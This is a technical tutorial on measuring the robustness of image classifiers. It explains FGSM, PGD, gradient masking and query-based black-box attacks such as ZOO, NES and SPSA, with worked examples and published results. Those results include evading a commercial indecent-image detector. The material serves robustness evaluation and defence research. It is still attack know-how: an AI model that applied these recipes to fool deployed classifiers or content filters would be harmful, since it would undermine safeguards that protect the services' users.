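# Measuring the adversarial robustness of image classifiers with gradient-estimation attacks

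## Adversarial perturbations, threat models and what a robust accuracy figure means

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that an attacker can make such networks mislabel an image by making changes almost too small for a person to notice. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example, and a classifier's adversarial robustness is its ability to keep returning the right label despite such changes. Attacks on learned classifiers began earlier. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces them to work on spam filters in 2004.

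The usual way to measure robustness is to attack the classifier on a set of test images and count how many it still classifies correctly. The count depends on the attack as well as the classifier, so a weak attack gives a misleadingly high score. Most published figures come from three image datasets: MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in a thousand classes).

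### Scores, loss and a one-step attack

For an image x, the network computes a score, or logit, for each class, and the classifier returns the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on image x when the correct label is y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it. Both rely on the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter (for training) or each pixel value (for an attack).

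*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny changes can be enough to fool a classifier. If an output is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude m, then shifting every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so with m = 0.01 and ε = 0.031 the output moves by almost 1. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move it by about 0.02.

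The same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which treats the loss as if it were linear near x and takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of L with respect to the pixels, and the method uses only its signs. Although the method is crude, it made one MNIST network mislabel 89.4% of the altered digits at ε = 0.25.

### Norms, and what ε stands for

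A claim of robustness means little until its author states what the attacker may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model that covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to produce any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). An attacker with unlimited capabilities could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck, so nearly all work on image classifiers uses a norm-bounded threat model, in which the attacker may change the image by at most ε, measured in a stated norm.

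Three norms are common. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, L2 is the Euclidean distance, and L0 is the number of values changed. For example, a grey image of four pixels might have brightnesses 100, 150, 200 and 50 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Changing them to 108, 142, 200 and 58 gives an L∞ distance of 8, an L2 distance of √(8² + 8² + 8²), or about 13.9, and an L0 distance of 3. This change is within an L∞ limit of 8. Changing only the third pixel by 9 would exceed that limit, even though the edit is smaller in both L2 and L0.

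The standard L∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8 brightness levels out of 255, which papers write as 8, 8/255 or 0.031 because most software divides brightnesses by 255. On ImageNet the usual limit is 4/255, though some early tests used 2/255. On MNIST it is 0.3, or about 77 levels. This is much larger than the other two, but MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits after changes of that size. At a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

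No norm matches human perception, as Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Carlini and colleagues argue that norm limits are still useful because a classifier that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. They add that withstanding such changes does not guarantee robustness to other attacks.

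### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Even a small limit allows too many images for an attacker to try them all. With ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take 17 settings, or fewer if it is near either end of the scale. Attackers therefore search, and the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made central to both attack and defence. For an L∞ limit, PGD runs as follows.

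1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or off the brightness scale, back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, and perhaps start again from another random point.

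In symbols, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Suppose a pixel has brightness 100, ε is 8 and α is 2. If the random start is 103 and the gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. FGSM would have moved the pixel from 100 to 108 in one step using a single gradient, whereas PGD can reverse direction if the gradient changes sign along the way.

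Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. The aim is to find parameters that do well against the worst permitted change δ:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates θ on the results. For CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8. Training on FGSM examples at such large limits did not work: the network overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and stayed defenceless against PGD.

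The loss surface has many separate peaks, so PGD could in principle miss one much higher than those it finds when approximating the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture is reasonable for the networks they tested, but it depends on those networks having informative gradients.

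### What the attacker can see

The remaining part of a threat model is knowledge. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sort attacks by the information each one needs:

- **Gradient-based attacks** need the network itself, so that the attacker can differentiate the loss. FGSM and PGD belong here.
- **Score-based attacks** need only the output scores or probabilities, from which the attacker can estimate a gradient numerically.
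- **Decision-based attacks** need only the final label.
- **Transfer attacks** need no gradients or scores from the target. The attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute network and hopes they carry over.

The last three are black-box attacks, and *BlackboxBench* (2023), a collection of attack implementations, still uses the same three groups. Transfer attacks can be very effective. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a substitute model using only the labels returned by a digit classifier that the company MetaMind hosted online. MetaMind's classifier then mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples built on the substitute.

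The convention for judging a defence, however, is to assume that the attacker fully knows how it works, an assumption cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. An attacker with full access to the network can also run every black-box attack, so full access should never give a weaker result. Mądry and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in several ways at ε = 8, and its accuracy under these attacks shows how much the choice matters.

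| Attack | Network used to compute gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Copy trained without adversarial examples | 86.0% |
| FGSM | Separately trained copy of the defended network | 67.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Separately trained copy of the defended network | 64.2% |
| FGSM | The defended network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The defended network itself | 50.0% |
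| PGD, 20 steps | The defended network itself | 45.8% |

An evaluator who stopped at the second row would have reported a nearly invulnerable classifier.

### Adversarial risk and obscurity

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, give this problem a precise form. Write m_θ for the model, ℓ for the loss on its output and N_ε(x) for the set of permitted inputs within ε of x. The adversarial risk is the average, over the data, of the worst loss within reach:

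L(θ) = E[ sup over x′ in N_ε(x) of ℓ(m_θ(x′), y) ]

Nobody can compute that supremum for a large network. What an evaluator computes is a surrogate, the average loss on the inputs that one particular attack f happens to find:

L̂(θ, f) = E[ ℓ(m_θ(f(θ, x, y)), y) ]

The difference between them is the model's obscurity to that attack:

Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

Let the loss be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. True robust accuracy is then 1 − L(θ), and the reported figure is 1 − L̂(θ, f). The reported figure exceeds the true one by the obscurity. The attack returns one member of N_ε(x), whose loss cannot be higher than the highest loss in the set, so obscurity is never negative. Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy over the images tested.

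Accuracy under one attack can be far higher than true robust accuracy. Uesato and colleagues tested PixelDefend, a defence that cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it, on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8/255. It kept 75% accuracy against FGSM examples transferred from the undefended network, but only 10% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from output differences. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most about 10%, and its obscurity to the transferred FGSM attack is at least 65 percentage points. Each SPSA run against this defence took a lot of computation, and a longer search might well have lowered the accuracy further.

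Running more attacks can tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy but never raise it, provided the evaluator counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. Suppose two attacks each leave 60 of 100 images correctly labelled, but succeed on entirely different images. Each alone suggests 60% robust accuracy, but only 20 images survive both. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within ε of a given image. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues judged that the robustness such proofs could certify was often orders of magnitude smaller than what the best unproved defences appeared to offer. The burden of proof therefore falls more heavily on the defender, who, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, has to show that no attack can succeed, when a single successful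 one refutes the defence.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is a common source of obscurity. Papernot and colleagues introduced the term for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. The adversarial examples still exist, but the attacker can no longer use the model's gradients to find them.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect. The input is a number x between 0 and 1, the score of the wrong class equals x, and the classifier errs whenever that score reaches 0.5. The clean input is 0.43 and ε is 0.1, so the attacker can choose any x from 0.33 to 0.53. The slope of the score is 1 everywhere, and one FGSM step reaches 0.53 and succeeds. Rounding the score down to the nearest tenth turns it into a staircase. Every input keeps its label, so inputs from 0.5 to 0.53 are still adversarial. But the score is now flat between jumps, so its slope at 0.43 is zero and FGSM leaves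 the input unchanged. PGD also fails unless its random start falls between 0.5 and 0.53, which has a probability of 15%. An evaluator using either attack would probably record the classifier as robust.

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, make the same point with a real design choice, returning only the top label instead of probabilities. The classifier's output then has zero gradient almost everywhere, but it still mislabels every image it mislabelled before.

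An attacker who can query scores can get around the staircase by estimating the slope from two points. The score is 0.5 at x = 0.53 and 0.3 at x = 0.33, and dividing the difference of 0.2 by the distance of 0.2 gives a slope of 1. But the estimate can fail if the points are too close together. At 0.44 and 0.42 the score is 0.4 both times, so the estimated slope is zero again. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) therefore goes too far in treating black-box attacks as unaffected by gradient masking. Brendel and colleagues had already warned that some training methods surround each image with a sharp-edged plateau, which hides both the gradient and numerical estimates of it.

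Masking can also arise by accident. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15, then attacked it at 0.3. FGSM succeeded on 10.12% of images when computed on the network itself and on 38.54% when computed on a substitute. An attacker with less information did almost four times as well, which should not happen if the network's own gradients are informative. Athalye and colleagues list this reversal among the symptoms of masking. Others are a single-step attack that beats an iterative one, random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks found none, and an attack that still fails on some images when ε is unlimited. Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them, because a defence may defeat the gradient-free attack for reasons other than robustness. In 2019, for instance, randomised classifiers defeated most such attacks.

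### Accuracy at a fixed ε, or distance to the nearest error

An evaluator can also search for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label and report the median size, instead of fixing ε and counting the images still classified correctly. Both measures can be read from a plot of robust accuracy against ε. Accuracy at a fixed ε is the height of the curve at that point, and the median size is the ε at which the curve falls to 50%, counting images that are misclassified from the start as size zero.

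Robust accuracy at a single perturbation limit ε can mislead. Suppose the nearest adversarial examples for five images lie at distances of 0.31, 0.31, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.33 for model A, and at 0.10, 0.20, 0.36, 0.40 and 0.50 for model B. At ε = 0.3, A scores 100% and B scores 60%. At ε = 0.35, A scores zero and B still scores 60%. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) reports a real case. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored higher at an L∞ limit of 0.3, but Binary ABS, one of the paper's own models, would have scored higher at 0.35. The adversarially trained network had learned to resist changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy drops sharply soon after that point.

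The median is independent of any chosen limit, but it does not show how easily the weakest images can be broken. Model B has the better median, 0.36 against 0.32, but an attacker limited to 0.1 can break one in five of its images. If a defence is claimed to be safe up to a stated ε, accuracy at that ε tests the claim. A plot of accuracy against ε is more useful than either number.

Measured distances also depend on the attack, since the nearest adversarial example an attack finds may not be the nearest that exists. On one undefended CIFAR-10 network, Brendel and colleagues measured a median squared L2 distance per pixel value of 0.000025 with FGSM and 0.0000056 with their own attack, which used only predicted labels. Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network with PGD and reported quite good accuracy even under L2 perturbations of size 4.5. Schott and colleagues took the best of many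 attacks on each image and found that the same network could be fooled by L2 perturbations as small as those that fool an undefended one.

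## Estimating a gradient from a model's outputs (2017–2018)

For the staircase classifier, we could estimate a slope that the exact derivative missed by using two scores and one division. An image has thousands of pixel values, each with its own slope, and every score requires a query, which is one run of the classifier on one image. The attacks of 2017 and 2018 differ mainly in the direction they shift the image before each query and in how many queries they make before updating the image.

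### The central difference and its cost

Let f(x) be a loss that the attacker can compute from the classifier's outputs on image x. A common choice is the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit and is negative when the classifier errs. Bhagoji, He and colleagues point out in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* that an attacker who sees only probabilities can still compute the margin. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus a constant shared by all classes, so the constant cancels when the attacker subtracts one logarithm from another.

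To find the slope for pixel value i, the attacker raises that value by a small amount δ, lowers it by δ, and queries both images:

ĝᵢ = [ f(x + δeᵢ) − f(x − δeᵢ) ] / 2δ

Here eᵢ is the vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, and δ is the probe size, as distinct from α, the distance that PGD moves in a step. A Taylor expansion gives the error of this central difference. With primes for derivatives with respect to pixel value i,

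f(x ± δeᵢ) = f ± δf′ + δ²f″/2 ± δ³f‴/6 + …

Subtracting the Taylor expansion of f(x − δeᵢ) from that of f(x + δeᵢ) cancels the f and f″ terms, and dividing by 2δ leaves f′ + δ²f‴/6 plus smaller terms. Halving δ cuts the error to about a quarter. A one-sided difference, which compares f(x + δeᵢ) with f(x), needs only D + 1 queries for all D pixel values, but it keeps the f″ term, so its error falls only in proportion to δ.

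The central difference needs 2D queries for each gradient:

| Image | Pixel values (D) | Queries per gradient (2D) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 1,568 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 6,144 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 301,056 |

Estimating the gradients for twenty steps of PGD on the ImageNet image would take about six million queries. An attacker with access to the network can compute each gradient with one forward and one backward pass. *Prior Convictions* (2018), a later paper on estimated gradients, says the basic method requires a prohibitive number of queries.

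For example, the loss f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ depends on three pixel values and has gradient (3, −1, 2). At x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) with δ = 0.1, raising x₁ to 0.6 gives a loss of 2.3 and lowering it to 0.4 gives 1.7. Dividing the difference of 0.6 by 2δ = 0.2 gives 3, the first component of the gradient. Two queries for each of the other two pixel values give −1 and 2, so six queries recover the whole gradient.

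### ZOO: moving before the gradient is complete

In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier whose inputs have 299 × 299 pixels. Estimating the full gradient once would have taken 536,406 queries, or about an hour and a half at 10 milliseconds each. ZOO, short for zeroth order optimisation, instead picks 128 pixel values at random in each iteration, estimates their slopes with δ = 0.0001, and changes only those values. Adam, an update rule that uses running averages of past slopes, sets the size of each change. One more query, at x itself, gives the curvature along each of the 128 values, which allows a Newton step instead, but Adam proved faster.

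ZOO minimises the squared L2 distance from the original image plus a constant c times a margin, with no fixed limit on the perturbation. Chen and colleagues computed the margin from log-probabilities because a well-trained classifier often gives one class nearly all the probability, leaving only tiny differences between the others.

On CIFAR-10, ZOO fooled the classifier on every image tested, with an average L2 change of 0.20. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which has the same form but uses exact gradients, averaged 0.18. ZOO took 3.4 minutes per image, compared with 12 seconds for Carlini–Wagner. Running the Carlini–Wagner attack on a substitute network and transferring the results succeeded only 25.3% of the time.

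For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues also had to reduce the number of unknowns. They searched over a noise image of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged it to full size before adding it to the photograph, which cut the unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. With 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, though its average L2 change was about three times that of the exact-gradient attack. It failed on a photograph of a bagel, which they wanted the classifier to call a grand piano, so they raised the resolution of the noise in stages to 128 × 128 and concentrated on the regions that had already changed most. The attack then first succeeded at iteration 15,227 of a run that lasted over four hours, whereas it never succeeded without the staged increase in resolution.

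### Measuring pixel values in groups

Bhagoji and colleagues kept the central difference but applied it to several pixel values at once. Their first method splits the values at random into groups of k, shifts the values in each group together, and divides the change in loss by 2δk. Every value in a group gets the same estimate, which is the average of the group's slopes. In the three-value example, grouping x₁ with x₃ gives (2.5, −1, 2.5), with all the signs right, and takes four queries instead of six. Grouping x₁ with x₂ gives (1, 1, 2), where the second sign is wrong.

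The second method uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. The attacker estimates the slope along each leading component and adds up the results. The attacker needs images that resemble the training data, and the estimate misses any part of the gradient outside the chosen components.

For an undefended CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8, Bhagoji and colleagues report these untargeted results:

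| Estimator | Steps | Queries per image | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central differences | 1 | 6,144 | 86.0% |
| 400 principal components | 1 | 800 | 66.9% |
| Random groups of 8 | 1 | 768 | 66.8% |
| Central differences | 10 | 61,440 | 100.0% |
| Random groups of 8 | 10 | 7,680 | 99.0% |

Grouping lowered the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points in a single step but by only one point over ten steps. Ten-step targeted attacks succeeded on 97% of images with random groups and 81% with principal components. A likely reason is that the groups are redrawn at every step, so their errors vary, while the components stay the same and always miss the same part of the gradient.

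The query savings over ZOO are large, but their exact size is unclear. In their main paper, Bhagoji and colleagues report that ZOO uses 1.5 million queries per MNIST image, but in the supplement they report 770,000. The lower figure fits ZOO's published settings, since 3,000 iterations with 128 pixel values per iteration and two queries per value take 768,000 queries. That total is for a single value of the constant c, and Chen and colleagues tried up to nine values.

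### Random directions: NES and SPSA

The next step was to shift every pixel value at once, each by a random amount. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, took their estimator from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of optimisation methods that need no derivatives. They considered the average loss over images scattered around x with Gaussian noise, E[f(x + σu)], where the entries of u are independent standard normal variables and σ plays the part of δ. The gradient of this average is

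∇ₓ E[f(x + σu)] = E[f(x + σu) u] / σ

The identity holds because moving x shifts the bell curve from which the noisy images come. The logarithm of the curve's density at the point x + σu changes with x at the rate u/σ, so each sampled loss enters the gradient with that weight. The right-hand side contains losses but no derivatives, and an attacker can approximate it by sampling. Pairing each u with −u reduces the noise, and with n pairs the estimate becomes

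ĝ = (1/n) Σ [ f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ) ] uᵢ / 2σ

This estimator takes a central difference along each random direction, multiplies it by that direction, and averages the results. *AutoZOOM* (2018) similarly replaced ZOO's coordinate-wise slopes with an average over random directions.

Uesato and colleagues instead used SPSA, which James Spall published in 1992. Each entry of its direction vectors is +1 or −1. The attack takes a loss f to minimise (they used the margin), an image x₀, a probe size δ, a step size α, a number of directions n and a number of steps T. Each step runs as follows:

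1. Draw n directions v₁, …, vₙ, choosing each of their D entries as +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Form vᵢ⁻¹ by replacing every entry of vᵢ with its reciprocal.
3. Query the model at xₜ + δvᵢ and xₜ − δvᵢ, and compute gᵢ = [ f(xₜ + δvᵢ) − f(xₜ − δvᵢ) ] vᵢ⁻¹ / 2δ.
4. Average the estimates and move downhill: x′ₜ = xₜ − α (1/n) Σ gᵢ.
5. Project: take as xₜ₊₁ the permitted image nearest to x′ₜ.

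The published pseudocode has x instead of xₜ in the second query, and its projection line measures distance from x₀ when it should measure distance from x′ₜ. The reciprocal in the second line above leaves entries of ±1 unchanged, but it explains why the directions use those entries. Spall's method divides by the entries of the direction, and a Gaussian entry can fall so close to zero that its reciprocal has no finite variance. NES multiplies by the entries, so it can use Gaussian directions safely. Bhagoji and colleagues describe SPSA as the Gaussian case of NES, which does not fit the version Uesato and colleagues used.

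In their main experiments, Uesato and colleagues replaced the plain step in line 4 with Adam and set δ to 0.01 and n to 8,192. As written, the algorithm then makes 16,384 queries per step, and they allowed up to 100 steps. They chose these settings to find adversarial examples reliably, with little regard for the number of queries, because they had full access to the defences they were testing.

### How accurate is the estimate?

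A single SPSA direction gives a poor estimate of the gradient of the three-value loss. With v = (1, −1, 1) and δ = 0.1, the two queries are at (0.6, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.6, 0.4). The losses are 2.6 and 1.4, so the slope is 1.2 / 0.2 = 6 and the estimated gradient is (6, −6, 6). A direction and its opposite give the same estimate, so the eight possible directions reduce to four cases.

| Direction v | Slope along v | Estimate | Squared error |
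|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 4 | (4, 4, 4) | 30 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 14 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 6 | (6, −6, 6) | 50 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 2 | (2, −2, −2) | 18 |
| Average | | (3, −1, 2) | 28 |

None of the four estimates is close to the true gradient, but their average equals it. Their average squared error is 28, twice the gradient's squared length of 14.

Both facts hold for any linear loss. If the gradient is g, the slope along v is g·v, and the estimate is ĝ = (g·v)v. The ith entry of ĝ is the sum over j of gⱼvⱼvᵢ. The product vⱼvᵢ is 1 when j = i. Otherwise it is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it averages to zero. Therefore E[ĝᵢ] = gᵢ, and the estimator is unbiased.

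For the error, note that v has squared length D. The squared length of the estimate is therefore D(g·v)², and by the same cancellation (g·v)² averages ‖g‖². The expected squared error of an unbiased estimate is its expected squared length minus the squared length of the true value:

E‖ĝ − g‖² = D‖g‖² − ‖g‖² = (D − 1)‖g‖²

Averaging the estimates from n independent directions divides the relative squared error by n, giving (D − 1)/n. Gaussian directions give (D + 1)/n, which is practically the same for an image.

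The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly 1/√(1 + (D − 1)/n). A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

| Image | Directions (n) | Queries (2n) | Relative squared error | Approximate cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 384 | 768 | 8.0 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 256 | 512 | 588 | 0.04 |
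| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 18.4 | 0.23 |

Random directions therefore don't save queries if the aim is an accurate gradient. With 2D queries, central differences recover the gradient of a linear loss exactly, while SPSA still has a relative squared error of almost 1. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) found a related drawback for noisy functions. With Gaussian or spherical sampling, the accuracy conditions that an optimiser needs hold only with some probability at each step.

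Random directions did much better than coordinates in attacks, however. Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA, NES and ZOO against an undefended ImageNet classifier at ε = 2, with up to 300 steps. The classifier had 75% accuracy on clean images, and the attacks left it with the following accuracy on 100 test images:

| Estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
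| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Under an L∞ limit, an attacker can change every pixel value by up to ε, and attacks that use random directions change all of them from the first step. With 256 estimates a step, ZOO changes at most 76,800 values over the whole run, about half the values in a 224 × 224 image. The comparison also puts ZOO at some disadvantage, because Uesato and colleagues left out its reduced noise image and selective sampling. On CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, all three attacks reduced accuracy to zero within 32,768 queries.

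Bhagoji and colleagues ranked SPSA lower. In their CIFAR-10 test, it succeeded on 88% of images using 7,680 queries, while random groups succeeded on 99%. But they took about 4,000 steps with two queries each, so every step followed a single random direction, and they found the method very sensitive to δ and α. The results are compatible if SPSA needs many directions per step to work reliably. NES and SPSA are almost indistinguishable, and Uesato and colleagues considered the choice among gradient-free methods relatively unimportant.

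### Choosing the probe size

The Taylor expansion suggests making δ as small as possible, but real outputs contain errors. Computers round them, and a service may round them further before returning them. If each loss value can be wrong by up to η, the difference between two of them can be wrong by 2η, and dividing by 2δ turns this into η/δ. If M is the largest size of the third derivative, the total error of a central difference is at most about

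Mδ²/6 + η/δ

The first term grows with δ and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest at δ = (3η/M)^(1/3). With M = 1 and η = 10⁻⁷, a typical error for 32-bit arithmetic, the best δ is about 0.007. If a service rounds its outputs to two decimal places, η is 0.005 and the best δ is about 0.25.

Bhagoji and colleagues observed both sides of this trade-off on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. With a logit loss, any δ from 0.0001 to 0.01 worked about equally well, and smaller values failed because the differences became too small to measure. When they rounded the classifier's probabilities to two decimal places, the single-step attack found no adversarial examples at δ = 0.01, though it had succeeded on 92.9% of images without rounding. At δ = 1 it succeeded on 7%, and an iterative attack that shifted 100 values together succeeded on 28%. Shifting many values at once helps because it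 changes the output more, so the change is more likely to survive rounding.

Published probe sizes range from 0.0001 for ZOO to 0.001 for NES and 0.01 for SPSA. They are not directly comparable, since ZOO changes one pixel value at a time and the other two change all of them at once. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, SPSA's probe moves each value by about 2.5 of the 255 brightness levels. ZOO's moves one value by a fortieth of a level, which would be lost to rounding if the target accepted only 8-bit images.

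### Why a finite step can find a hidden slope

The staircase example rounds each score down to the nearest tenth, so the derivative at the clean input, 0.43, is zero. A central difference also gives zero for any δ up to 0.03, because both scores round down to 0.4. At δ = 0.04 the queries are at 0.47 and 0.39, the scores are 0.4 and 0.3, and the estimated slope is 0.1 / 0.08 = 1.25. At δ = 0.05 or 0.1 the estimate is exactly 1, the slope of the ramp before rounding.

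The central difference can see past the flat stair because it is the exact derivative of a different function. Let f̄(x) be the average of f over the interval from x − δ to x + δ. Moving x slightly to the right adds a sliver at the right end of the interval and drops one at the left, so the average changes at the rate

f̄′(x) = [ f(x + δ) − f(x − δ) ] / 2δ

Averaging the staircase over an interval as wide as one stair turns it back into a straight ramp, whose slope is 1 everywhere.

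NES does the same with a bell-shaped average. At σ = 0.03, the smoothed staircase has a slope of about 0.89 at 0.43, so the attack would find a useful direction. Ilyas and colleagues used σ = 0.001, which puts the nearest jump 30 standard deviations away, so in practice every sample would return the same score. SPSA differs slightly in that the expected value of each entry in its estimate is a central difference in one pixel value, averaged over random shifts of ±δ in all the others.

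Smoothing also helps when a gradient exists but is misleading. Suppose the loss is x + 0.01 sin(1000x), a steady slope of 1 with a tiny ripple. Its derivative, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11 and has the wrong sign almost half the time. A central difference with δ = 0.1 is always within 0.1 of the steady slope. Uesato and colleagues chose SPSA for cases where exact gradients are unavailable or unhelpful, and gave rapid oscillations in the loss as one example where finite probes might do better. But a large δ can average away a narrow region of adversarial examples, and some later defences distort the loss over distances larger than the usual probes.

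### Putting the estimate into PGD

Once the attacker has an estimate ĝₜ, the rest of PGD stays the same:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(ĝₜ) )

The sign is plus for a loss that the attacker wants to raise, such as cross-entropy on the correct label, and minus for the margin. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) describes this family of attacks as an estimator joined to a standard white-box attack, and each part can usually be swapped for another of its kind. Ilyas and colleagues combined NES with signed PGD steps, while Bhagoji and colleagues used central differences in both FGSM and its iterative form. An attack with an accurate estimate is nearly as effective as one with the exact gradient. On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, for example, iterative central differences matched the exact-gradient attack, with 100% success and almost the same average distortion.

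Even rough estimates can work, partly because a signed step depends only on the signs of the slopes, not their sizes. If the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed and the loss is close to linear, a signed step along the estimate raises the loss by about as much as one along the true gradient, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient. With 384 directions on CIFAR-10, each step raises the loss about a third as much as an exact one. Over successive steps, the estimates' independent errors partly cancel, while their components along the true gradient add up.

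The NES attack on ImageNet relied heavily on this. Each estimate used 50 queries for 268,203 pixel values, so its cosine with the true gradient would have been about 0.01. Ilyas and colleagues added momentum, which averages recent estimates. Their targeted attack at ε = 0.05 still succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to estimate a single gradient by central differences.

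The savings matter most against commercial services. Ilyas and colleagues reported that the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that rate, a typical NES attack would cost about $22, and one central-difference gradient for an image of the same size would cost about $1,280. Bhagoji and colleagues attacked Clarifai's detector of indecent images using random groups that started at 10,000 values each. They got 20 of 21 images past it, with an average of 228 queries per success. An evaluator who owns the model is limited only by computing time, and can use thousands of directions per step, as Uesato and colleagues did.

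### Attacks that see only the label

Rounding the score in the staircase example changes no labels, so the flat steps don't affect an attack that uses only labels. But labels stay constant over large regions and change only at the boundaries between them, which makes such an attack difficult in a different way.

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that the classifier already mislabels. For an untargeted attack this can be random noise, and for a targeted attack it can be any image of the target class. Each iteration proposes a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original photograph constant, followed by a small move towards the photograph. If the classifier still mislabels the new image, the attacker keeps it, and otherwise discards it. The attack also tunes its step sizes. Near a flat decision boundary, about half the sideways moves should still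 be adversarial, so a much lower share means that the moves are too long. The attack has converged when the moves towards the photograph shrink to zero.

The method never estimates a gradient, yet it can find perturbations as small as those of gradient-based attacks. On the ImageNet network ResNet-50, its median squared L2 distance per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, another attack that uses exact gradients. However, it is slow, requiring up to 1.2 million queries per image according to Bhagoji and colleagues.

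Ilyas and colleagues applied NES to labels by adding small random changes to the current image and using the share of changed copies that received the target label in place of the missing score. Near the boundary, this share varies smoothly even though the label itself changes abruptly, so NES can estimate the share's gradient. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 ImageNet images but needed a median of 2.7 million queries, over 200 times as many as with scores.

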